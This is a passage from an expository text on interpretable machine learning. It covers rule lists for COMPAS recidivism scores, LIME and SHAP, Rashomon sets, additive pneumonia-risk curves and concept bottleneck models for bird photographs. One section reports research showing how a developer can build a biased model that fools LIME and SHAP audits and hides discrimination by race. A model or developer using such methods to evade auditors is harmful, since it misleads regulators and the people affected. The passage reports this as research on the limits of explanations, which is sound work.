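CORELS looks for the list with the lowest sum of the share of people it misclassifies and a penalty of 0.005 for each rule. An extra rule therefore has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the algorithm works out the best total that any continuation of an unfinished list could reach, and discards the unfinished list if a finished one has already done better. When no unfinished lists remain, the best finished list is provably optimal for the training data.

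Angelino and colleagues split the data in ten different ways, each time training a rule list on nine-tenths of the records and testing on the rest. The rule lists were right in 66.5% of cases on average and COMPAS in 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from one split to another, so the half-point difference means little. Predicting that nobody reoffends would be right about 54% of the time. The comparison puts COMPAS at some disadvantage by reducing its ten-point score to a yes or no. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, questions how ProPublica put together its two-year data, so the percentages are more useful for comparing the models than as estimates of accuracy elsewhere.

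For a 19-year-old man with no record, the first rule fully explains the prediction. A judge can also see what the list leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge, and allow for it. COMPAS leaves out the current charge too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Being readable doesn't make the list fair. Angelino and colleagues found that, like COMPAS, it wrongly flags black defendants much more often than white ones. A likely reason is visible in the rules, which rely on youth and previous offences. Black defendants in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 previous crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. A critic can therefore argue about whether courts should count previous offences this way, without first having to establish that the model counts them.

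### How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

ProPublica's regression summarised thousands of scores at once, whereas LIME and another post-hoc method, SHAP, explain one prediction at a time. Both only need to run the model, so they work on secret formulas as well as on neural networks.

LIME takes the case it is meant to explain and makes many slightly altered copies by adding random noise to the features. It runs the opaque model on each copy and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with the copies closest to the original counting most. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write this as a search for the weighted sum g that minimises

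Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) measures how close the copy is to the original, and Ω(g) penalises explanations with many features. The weights of g are the explanation. They describe how f behaves near this one case, but f may not contain them.

SHAP has the same general form, but its π and Ω yield the Shapley values, which the bank's procedure for stating reasons also used. It makes each altered copy by keeping some of the person's features and replacing the others with values from a background group of people. The shares always add up to the difference between the person's prediction and the background group's average prediction.

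As the imaginary lender's model showed, the Shapley values of a linear model are the contributions read from its weights. To see why, suppose that

f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ

and let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in a set S keep the person's values and the rest come from randomly chosen people. This is known as the marginal definition, because it draws the replacement values without regard to the features that stay fixed. If μⱼ is the average of feature j, then

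v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ (for j in S) + Σ wⱼμⱼ (for j not in S)

Adding feature i to S replaces wᵢμᵢ with wᵢxᵢ and leaves everything else alone, so

v(S with i) − v(S) = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This difference is the same whichever features are already in S. The Shapley value is an average of these differences, so it also equals wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). For a model like this, the weights and SHAP give the same explanation, as long as both use the average as the baseline.

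Under the marginal definition, a feature the model never uses gets a share of zero. Some versions of SHAP instead choose replacement values that fit the features already known, which can give such a feature a nonzero share. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and averages 5 overall, but averages 6 among people of a defendant's race because they tend to be younger. If race and age are the two features, learning his race first raises the expected score by 1, while learning it after his age adds nothing. Race's share is the average of the two, 0.5.

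### Why half the credit can mean the whole effect

The two routes give different results when features interact, as short history and high utilisation did in Shanklin and colleagues' example. A simple case is f = x₁ · x₂, where the prediction is 1 when both features equal 1, and 0 at the baseline, where both equal 0. Whichever feature switches to 1 first adds nothing, and the second adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of one half, yet setting either one back to 0 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.

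The first CORELS rule works this way. If we compare a 19-year-old man with a 30-year-old woman, neither of whom has previous offences, his age and sex each get half the credit for the prediction that he will reoffend. A reader could easily conclude that being older would halve his risk score, but the prediction would switch to "no" if he were either 30 or a woman.

The model ½x₁ + ½x₂ also gives each feature a Shapley value of one half, and in that model each feature does account for half the effect. A reader can't tell from the Shapley values alone which of the two models made the prediction, but can tell from the formulas. If x₁ and x₂ can vary continuously, LIME instead gives each feature in the product a weight of about 1, because near the point where both are 1, a small change in either feature changes the product by about the same amount as the feature itself changed.

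All of these numbers are correct. The Shapley values divide up the difference from the baseline, and LIME's weights predict the effect of small changes. People who aren't told which of these an attribution measures may well use it for the wrong purpose. As with the disagreement between tests of faithfulness, it matters what the explanation is meant to show.

### Explanations made to mislead

A company can deliberately exploit post-hoc methods to hide bias in its model. Slack and colleagues imagined a company that has to satisfy customers or regulators who can run its biased model but can't look inside it. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial cases, which often look quite different from real people's data. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not on the artificial cases.

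One of these models judged defendants in the COMPAS data purely by race. When the researchers disguised it with a single irrelevant feature, LIME ranked that feature most important for every defendant in the test data. A version designed to fool SHAP kept race from being ranked first for 84% of them. This version matched the undisguised model less closely, giving the same prediction in only 91% of cases. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The experiment shows that a dishonest developer can hide discrimination from these methods, but it doesn't measure how often the methods mislead when nobody is trying to fool them.

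Researchers have since proposed defences against such attacks, including *SHLIME* (2025). But *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that there is no single true explanation for a post-hoc method to find. A company in a dispute with a customer therefore has enough freedom to produce an explanation that the customer can't contest, and may not need a model built to fool a particular method.

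Honest users have the same freedom and may not notice it. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) reviews comparisons covering more than 50 explanation methods, in fields from healthcare to criminal justice, and reports that the methods disagree strongly and systematically. In studies with human experts, no method came out as the most trustworthy, and people mostly preferred explanations that matched what they already believed.

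### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her premise is that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and the people affected can't tell that theirs is wrong.

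This argument is convincing for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not for counterfactuals, which are true of the case at hand. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may mean different things for different people, and the decision may depend on facts outside the database. These are good reasons to doubt that a counterfactual is useful, but they don't make it false.

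Her next premise is that readable models needn't be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features. Besides CORELS, she cites a 2018 competition in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable additive model won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

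Rudin also offers a theoretical reason. Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so there may be a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy, known as the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. She suspects this is common but doesn't claim it is guaranteed.

COMPAS is a weak test of this premise. Experts designed it without machine learning, so matching it says little about what a modern black box could achieve. It is stronger evidence that, according to Angelino and colleagues, the rule lists also matched random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. But reoffending seems hard to predict from these records by any method, and simple models probably do best in comparisons where there is little to learn. Lumadjeng and colleagues' loan equation lost more than a quarter of its performance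 when they reduced it to a directional rule, although a short model trained from scratch might have done better. (The next section looks at the accuracy of additive models.)

Rudin concludes from these premises that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well readable alternatives perform. She concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. The weaker proposal seems easier to defend, because it would produce the evidence needed to decide whether the second premise holds in a particular field.

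In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Swamy and colleagues agree with Rudin about post-hoc explanations but reject a return to traditional models. They expect developers to keep choosing large neural networks for their capabilities, and want those networks to be readable by design. In one of their proposals, InterpretCC, part of the network selects a few groups of features for each case and passes only those groups to smaller networks that make the prediction. The user receives the prediction along with the groups it used.

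However, the smaller networks are still neural networks, so the user doesn't learn how they used the features. Rudin makes the same complaint about heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. Swamy and colleagues also concede that an InterpretCC explanation is only as actionable as its features. In their breast-cancer example, the features are measurements of cell nuclei, which a patient can't change.

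### Equally accurate models that give different reasons

The Rashomon set also gives Rudin's critics an argument. Equally accurate models may give the same person different reasons, even if all of them are transparent. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where equally good models make conflicting predictions, from explanation multiplicity, where several explanations of the same case seem equally plausible. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) traces such differences to developers' choices of features and training data, to noise in the data, and to randomness in training.

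CORELS shows both kinds of multiplicity. In about three of the ten splits, it produced a list with an extra rule, which predicts reoffending for people aged 23–25 with two or three previous offences. That list predicts that a 24-year-old with two previous offences will reoffend, while the list above predicts that they won't. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes how such a conflict in medicine could send the same patient to intensive care or only to monitoring, depending on which model the hospital happened to choose.

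The stated reason for a prediction can change even when no prediction does. For a 19-year-old man with five previous offences, the list above stops at the first rule, so the stated reason is that he is young and male. All three rules predict reoffending, so a developer could move the third rule to the top without changing anybody's prediction. The reason would then be that he has more than three previous offences. If two of those offences were clerical errors, this reason might encourage him to correct his record, but the rule about young men would still apply and the prediction would stay the same. The court could avoid this problem by telling him every rule that applies to him.

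There is no such easy remedy when equally accurate models use different features or weights. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that models in the Rashomon set often give conflicting feature attributions. It also warns that advice on how to get a better decision may stop working once the developer replaces the model. An applicant could spend a year paying off debt because it was the main reason for one model's decision, and then find that the replacement gives more weight to the length of her credit history.

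Rudin sees multiplicity partly as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. They can also choose one whose reasons suit them, so transparency doesn't remove developers' freedom to choose, but it does limit when they can use it. Once a court adopts and publishes a rule list, the same rules apply to everyone, while a company with a secret model can choose a different post-hoc method for each complaint.

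Developers can also settle some of the choices before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes fixing the set of concepts, the baseline and the additive form of the explanation, so that every training run produces explanations in the same terms and their reasons are easier to compare. But each run still learns its own numbers, so two equally accurate models could give the same person different main reasons.

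## A pneumonia risk model: explanations read from curves

A scorecard is easy to read because the lender only has to add, but someone must first decide where each range starts and ends. A generalised additive model also works by adding, but a computer fits a curve for each feature, so nobody has to set the ranges. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained such a model to predict whether a patient with pneumonia would die. One of its curves gives patients with asthma a lower risk than those without it. This correctly describes the hospital records, but it would have been dangerous to send patients home because of it.

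### One curve for each feature

The model is

score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

A function fᵢ replaces the imaginary lender's fixed weight. The function can rise steeply, level off or fall again. If every function is a straight line, the model is an ordinary weighted sum. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the score is in log-odds, as it was for the scorecard.

The zero on each curve is as arbitrary as the zero for the scorecard's points, since a developer could add 1 to the age curve and subtract 1 from b without changing any prediction. As *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains, developers usually shift each curve so that its average over the population is zero. A contribution above zero then means more risk than average. The model therefore already has the kind of baseline that the lender with the scorecard had to choose before it could state its reasons.

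Some effects depend on two features at once. In the pneumonia records, risk rises with age among people without cancer, but among people with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The extended model adds terms for such pairs:

score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis. An explanation can list "age and cancer together" as a separate item, while Shapley values would divide their joint effect between the two features. But the formula again allows more than one set of terms for the same predictions, because part of the effect of age could move between the age curve and the pair term. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) describes a step called purification, which puts everything that depends on age alone into the age curve.

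### How the computer learns a curve

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is a modern additive model that Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as free software in *InterpretML*. Boosting means building a prediction out of many small corrections.

Training starts from a model with no curves, as *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes. The computer takes the first feature, say age, and grows a shallow decision tree that uses only age to predict the model's errors. Suppose the tree shows that patients over 67 die more often than the model predicts, and that adding 0.40 to their log-odds would correct this. The computer multiplies this correction by a small learning rate before adding it to the age curve. With a learning rate of 0.01, the curve rises by 0.004 for everyone over 67. The computer then does the same for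 the next feature, using the errors that remain. After the last feature it returns to age, and it typically repeats this cycle thousands of times.

The steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters. Because each tree uses a single feature, the computer can merge all the age trees into one curve, as *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) explains. The curve is flat within each range of ages, so it amounts to a table with one value per range.

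Caruana and colleagues used an earlier version of this method. They first fitted the curves for single features, then searched for pairs of features that helped explain the remaining errors, keeping 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. They repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients and used the spread of the results to calculate error bars, which are wide where there were few patients.

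### Adding up one patient's risk

To explain a prediction, the computer looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the values to the baseline. Consider an 86-year-old woman with asthma and a temperature above 41.5 °C:

| | Contribution to log-odds | Running total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Temperature above 41.5 °C | +1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
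| Asthma | −0.30 | −1.15 | 24% |

The first three contributions are approximate values from Caruana and colleagues. The value for asthma is invented, and the example assumes that her other contributions cancel out.

Each feature's contribution in log-odds is fixed, but its contribution in percentage points depends on the order in which we add the features. Age raises her risk by four percentage points if we add it first, and by seven if we add it after her fever. A display that shows a doctor the percentage points from each feature therefore depends on an arbitrary order. Saying that being 86 multiplies her odds of dying by about 1.4 would be safer, since that factor is the same whatever else is wrong with her.

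### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large US project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions. But a rule-learning program trained on one of the project's datasets had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too.

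The researchers could have dealt with the asthma pattern, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried more about similar patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, a neural network might have learned to recommend sending them home. They therefore chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but had weights they could read and change.

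Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and describes each with 46 features, from age to chest X-ray findings. Their model again gave patients with asthma a lower risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, say only that researchers suspect this.

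If that is right, the model correctly estimates patients' risk when they receive the care usually given to people like them. But a hospital deciding whether to admit patients needs to know their risk if they are sent home. Suppose it admits everyone whose predicted risk is above 25%. Without asthma, the woman in the table would have a predicted risk of 30%, and the hospital would admit her. Her asthma lowers the prediction to 24%, so the hospital would send her home without the treatment that made patients like her seem safe.

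The explanation "asthma lowered her score by 0.30" would be perfectly faithful. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the danger either, because those with asthma would have received the same intensive care. Someone has to look at the curve and know enough medicine to find it odd. (A later section covers causal models, which aim to predict the effect of a decision.)

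Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

### Editing the curves

Since the score is a sum, a developer can change one curve without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

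Wang and colleagues built a tool for this called GAM Changer. Users select part of a curve and can level it, replace a bump with a straight line, delete the effect, or make the curve only rise. To make a curve only rise, the tool finds the rising curve that needs the smallest changes, giving more weight to ranges with more patients. It also shows which patients each edit affects and how the edit changes accuracy, and it keeps a history so that users can undo edits.

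Wang and colleagues worked with a physician and used the tool to remove the effect of asthma from the pneumonia model. This would raise the predicted risk for the woman in the example from 24% to 30%. They call the edit conservative because asthma may increase the risk.

They also found that predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. There were few patients that old, so the drop may have been an accident of the data. The physicians feared that the lower predictions would deprive very old people of care, so the team levelled the curve. This affected 28 of 5,000 sampled patients, and the model wrongly classified two more of them as likely to die than it had before the change. The tool also showed that women were over-represented among those affected.

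A second model predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve fell for children with extremely low blood pressure. Many of these readings were probably measurement errors, but a physician still raised that part of the curve to a high level because false alarms seemed better than missed cases. For prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm, Wang and colleagues might make the opposite edit. Doctors can therefore edit a curve to reflect their priorities as well as their medical knowledge.

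Accuracy on past patients is a poor test of such edits. Patients with asthma did die less often, so removing the effect should make predictions about them slightly worse. Wang and colleagues provide good evidence that doctors can act on curves. They report that a large hospital will adapt the edited sepsis model, but they give no results from patients, so their paper doesn't yet show that acting on curves improves care.

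Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model of loan repayment. One curve gave applicants a lower chance of repaying if they had almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans, but two of the five removed it anyway. One reasoned that other features would cover inexperience, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt.

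Both had said that they need to remove strange patterns because US lenders must explain refusals to applicants. The duty to state reasons can therefore change the model. For example, a lender may smooth out a curve to avoid telling a refused applicant that she owes too little. One of them also worried that anyone could use the tool to add whatever relationship they liked. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards can't prevent biased or malicious edits.

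### When several curves share one effect

Deleting a curve removes an effect completely only if no other curve contains part of it. Suppose the pneumonia data also recorded inhaler use, and the patients who used inhalers were exactly those with asthma. The model could assign the whole −0.30 to asthma or to inhaler use, or split it between them in any proportion, without changing any prediction.

An EBM splits the effect almost evenly between asthma and the inhaler. With a learning rate of 0.01, each round fits the asthma curve to 1% of the remaining error and then the inhaler curve to 1% of what is left, so the inhaler curve gets 99% as much. Each curve ends up at about −0.15, and a developer who deletes the asthma curve removes only half the effect. Dropping asthma from the data and retraining would be worse, because the inhaler curve would then account for the full −0.30. One healthcare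 data scientist in Wang and colleagues' study said they normally deal with implausible curves by removing features.

Caruana and colleagues warn that curves change when developers add or remove correlated features and retrain. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) see this as a possible remedy and suggest adding a feature for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist. They expect asthma would then raise the predicted risk, as doctors think it should, but they don't test this. The new feature could account only for earlier care, since intensive care comes after the decision the model is meant to inform.

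Caruana and colleagues' second model shows how shared effects can distort a list of reasons. It predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, and it has more than 4,000 terms. For one patient with a predicted probability of 93%, the largest contributions were:

| | Patient's value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays, ever | 40 | 0.314 |
| Hospital stays, last 12 months | 19 | 0.302 |
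| Hospital stays, last 6 months | 10 | 0.278 |
| Hospital stays, last 3 months | 4 | 0.214 |
| Amoxicillin, an antibiotic | large doses | 0.199 |
| Verapamil, a heart drug | large doses | 0.187 |

The first four rows all measure how often the patient had been in hospital, and together they contribute 1.11. If the model contained only one of these counts, its contribution would probably be much larger than 0.314. Grouping related features, as the Wells Fargo procedure does for loans, would give a doctor one reason instead of four overlapping ones.

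A short list of the largest terms can leave out most of the explanation. The average patient's risk was 8.91%, so this patient's log-odds were about 4.95 above the baseline. The six listed terms add up to 1.49, or 30% of that difference, and thousands of smaller terms make up the rest.

### Language models that describe the curves

Reading dozens of curves takes time, and some researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues turned each curve into text by listing its ranges and values. The text for the whole pneumonia model was too long for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, to process at once, so they had it describe one curve at a time and then summarise its descriptions.

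Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested GPT-4 on the basic skills this requires, using 31 curves from several datasets. GPT-4 read the correct value in 64 of 75 attempts and found the largest jump in 27 of the 31 curves. They also tested whether it could tell if a curve only rises or only falls, after adding an upside-down copy of each curve. It recognised 11 of the 12 such curves but misclassified 9 of the other 50, most of them near misses. GPT-3.5, an older model, read only 3 of the 75 values correctly.

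A language model might also repeat what it learned about the subject in training instead of describing the curve. To check this, Bordt and colleagues swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 wrote that being male improved the chances of survival and called this counterintuitive. It also correctly described inverted curves from a model for classifying flowers. These results are encouraging, but they come from only a couple of examples.

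A correct reading of the curve and correct arithmetic can still produce a wrong explanation. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old with pneumonia. It found the right value on the age curve, 0.29, converted it directly into a probability and answered 57.2%. The researchers call this correct, but it leaves out the model's baseline of −2.20. Including the baseline gives log-odds of −1.91, or a risk of about 13% if the patient's other contributions cancel out. A family told 57% would badly overestimate the danger.

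Lengerich and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to list surprising patterns in the pneumonia model. It identified some impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein, and an odd fall in risk at very high levels of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. A clinician rated its comments on creatinine as accurate and potentially useful. But its list of the six most surprising features leaves out asthma, which is recorded in the dataset. The list includes the fall in risk as blood pressure rises, which is less strange than GPT-4's answer suggested, because very low blood pressure is a warning sign in a severe infection. GPT-3.5 invented five surprises when the researchers asked for them without giving it a model.

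These tests used language models from 2023, and Lengerich and colleagues doubted that the models of the time could explain an opaque model directly. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports that a newer language model can do so just by querying the opaque model. The language model found planted flaws in 96% of blinded runs, which covered 24 flawed models. Its descriptions were more faithful than an additive imitation fitted by an analyst, but much longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. A program written for the task also found nearly all the flaws.

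This weakens the argument that developers need a readable model to find its faults. But nobody planted the asthma pattern, which came from real medical practice. Of the relationships the language model reported as unexpected, only about one in nine held up in later patients. Readable curves also make a fault easier to correct, because a developer can change the curve directly.

### Accuracy compared with opaque models

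In *Inherently interpretable machine learning* (2025), Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus contrast readable models with post-hoc explanation. Developers are more likely to adopt such models if they don't have to give up accuracy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, but cites earlier papers for this. Some of the measurements behind such claims are quite old.

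The first two rows of the table show AUCs from Caruana and colleagues, and the remaining rows show AUCs from Nori and colleagues. For pneumonia, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Dataset | Cases | Logistic regression | Additive curves | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
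| Pneumonia deaths | 14,199 | 0.843 | **0.858** | 0.846 | 0.849 |
| Hospital readmission | 296,724 | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.767 | **0.784** |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.895 | **0.916** | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | **0.995** | **0.995** | 0.992 | **0.995** |
| Lost phone customers | 7,043 | 0.804 | **0.851** | 0.824 | 0.850 |
| Income | 32,561 | 0.907 | **0.928** | 0.903 | 0.922 |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.950 | **0.981** |

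The additive models come first or very close to first on every dataset, so these data show little sign of a trade-off between readability and accuracy. Part of the advantage over logistic regression comes from letting the computer choose the ranges. When Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia model on ranges that doctors had chosen, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

However, both sets of figures come from researchers who developed the additive methods, and Nori and colleagues ran every method with its default settings. On card fraud, LightGBM scored only 0.685 while XGBoost, a similar boosting method, scored 0.981. This gap suggests that the defaults suited one of them badly, and tuning every method might have changed the ranking.

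The pneumonia comparison also leaves out neural networks, the most accurate method from the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues report that they beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them level with the additive model or slightly ahead. On another pneumonia dataset, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, but there is no figure for an additive model.

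These results are too old to show how additive models compare with the opaque methods of 2026. A hospital or lender can compare the two on its own data by training both and testing them on the same cases. Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies to publish the result.

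## Bird classifiers: explanations from concept scores and prototypes

The features of the pneumonia model have names, so a doctor can compare its age curve with what she knows about age. A photograph consists of thousands of pixels, and people can't interpret a weight on a single pixel. Some researchers therefore build image networks with a readable layer in the middle and use that layer to explain the network's predictions. In a concept bottleneck model, this layer holds scores for named properties such as "yellow belly". In a prototype network, it holds similarity scores to pieces of stored photographs.

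Much of this research uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which of 312 properties the bird had and how certain they were. After the readable layer, the calculation can be as simple as adding up a scorecard. But an opaque network still produces the scores, so a model can add them up correctly even if they are mislabeled.

### From photograph to concepts to species

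Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two parts:

species = f(g(x))

The first part, g, turns the photograph x into a list of concept scores. The second part, f, predicts the species from those scores alone. For birds, g is a large image network, and f computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the properties and gave every photograph of a species the same labels by majority vote. For example, if most photographs of crows show black wings, every photograph of a crow is labeled as having black wings.

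Training uses two losses, or measures of error. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the concept labels, and the task loss measures mistakes about the species. Joint training minimises both together:

task loss + λ · concept loss

With a small λ, the network can change what a concept means if this helps it identify the species. Koh and colleagues also trained the two parts separately. In the sequential version, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's scores. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels and receives g's scores, including any errors, only when the model is in use.

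The joint model named the right species for 80% of test photographs and the two separate versions for about 76%, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. All three versions got about 97% of the concepts right. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the concepts from the ordinary network after training, they got 91% right.

### Correcting a score

Suppose an imaginary model gives a photograph 0.9 for "yellow belly", 0.2 for "hooked beak" and 0.7 for "black wings". For one species, the weights are 2, −1.5 and 1, so its total is

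(2 × 0.9) + (−1.5 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.7) = 2.2.

A rival species has weights of 1, 1.5 and 0.5 and a total of 1.55, so the model predicts the first species. A birdwatcher notices that the beak is clearly hooked and changes the second score to 1. The first species' total falls to 1.8 − 1.5 + 0.7 = 1.0 and the rival's rises to 2.75, so the model now predicts the rival.

Researchers call such a correction an intervention. It lets users act on the explanation, and they may find it easier to recognise a hooked beak than to name the species. An intervention differs from recourse because it changes the model's concept scores for the bird, not the bird itself.

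Koh and colleagues tested interventions by having a program replace the model's scores with the true labels. On knee X-rays, where the model predicts the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts (all the wing colours form one group, for example). The program chose the groups at random, so many of its corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird.

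No birdwatcher or radiologist took part. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same properties.

The training method also affected how much corrections helped. The independent version benefited most, presumably because its second part had learned from true labels. An X-ray model trained jointly with a very small λ became slightly worse when the program corrected its scores. Corrections also helped less when f was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, which is a problem for anyone who wants a model that is both easy to read and easy to correct. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

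### When a score has the wrong name

Concept leakage occurs when a score carries information beyond the concept it names. Suppose two species both have yellow bellies, but the network recognises their heads and gives one species 0.95 for "yellow belly" and the other 0.80. The second part of the model can use this difference to tell them apart. With a weight of 2, the scores contribute 1.9 and 1.6. These contributions are calculated correctly, but it would be false to tell a reader that the belly made the difference, because the scores differ only because of the heads.

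*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, because the score reveals more about the species than the concept itself does. In inter-concept leakage, one concept's score contains extra information about another concept.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They cite an early warning from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), where heat maps for concepts such as leg colour covered the whole bird. They also found that the majority-vote labels matched what the online workers had recorded for each photograph in only about 82% of cases, partly because a species label may list a leg colour even if the legs are out of view.

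This casts doubt on the 97% concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues reported. A network that followed the evidence in each photograph would agree with the species labels about 82% of the time. To do much better, a network has to recognise the species and fill in what such birds usually look like. Koh and colleagues took accurate concepts as a sign that the scores measured the concepts they were named after, but with these labels high accuracy may be a sign that they did not.

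Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the workers' records without the photographs. The best one named the right species in 37.5% of cases, while concept models often exceed 70%. The records contain mistakes and leave out visible details, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but the recorded concepts don't account for most of the concept models' accuracy.

To find out where the rest came from, Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on. They then froze the scores and trained a weighted sum to predict the species from them:

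| Area behind each concept score | Concepts right | Species right, from the scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Replacing the whole photograph with the largest patch lowered concept accuracy by about 5 points but species accuracy by 29. Much of the species information in the concept scores therefore came from elsewhere in the picture, though Saralajew and colleagues caution that the networks may also differ in other ways. When they trained the 33-pixel model jointly, its species accuracy rose from 43% to 55% while its concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. Training the network to identify species therefore distorted the concepts even when it received only patches.

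A small patch can still be in the wrong place. For concepts about the head, the patch with the highest score was close to the head in 80% of cases, but for concepts about the body, it was close to the body in only 18%. The head is a good clue to the species, and all photographs of a species had the same labels, so the network could use the head to predict the labels for other parts. Training on the records for individual photographs reduced this problem but did not remove it. The figures became 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

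Concept embedding models, a popular extension, give each concept a list of numbers as well as a score, and the final part of the model uses the lists. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, its score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. Predictions made from the displayed scores gave the right species in 70% of cases, compared with 77% for the model itself. An explanation read from the scores therefore leaves out part of the computation and may also misname what it includes.

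This also weakens the case for interventions. If the "hooked beak" score tracks signs of the species, the final part of the model has learned to use it that way. A birdwatcher who corrects the score after looking at the beak then enters a number with a different meaning. Saralajew and colleagues didn't test interventions, so their results show why corrections might lead to wrong predictions but not how often they do.

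### Attempts to stop leakage

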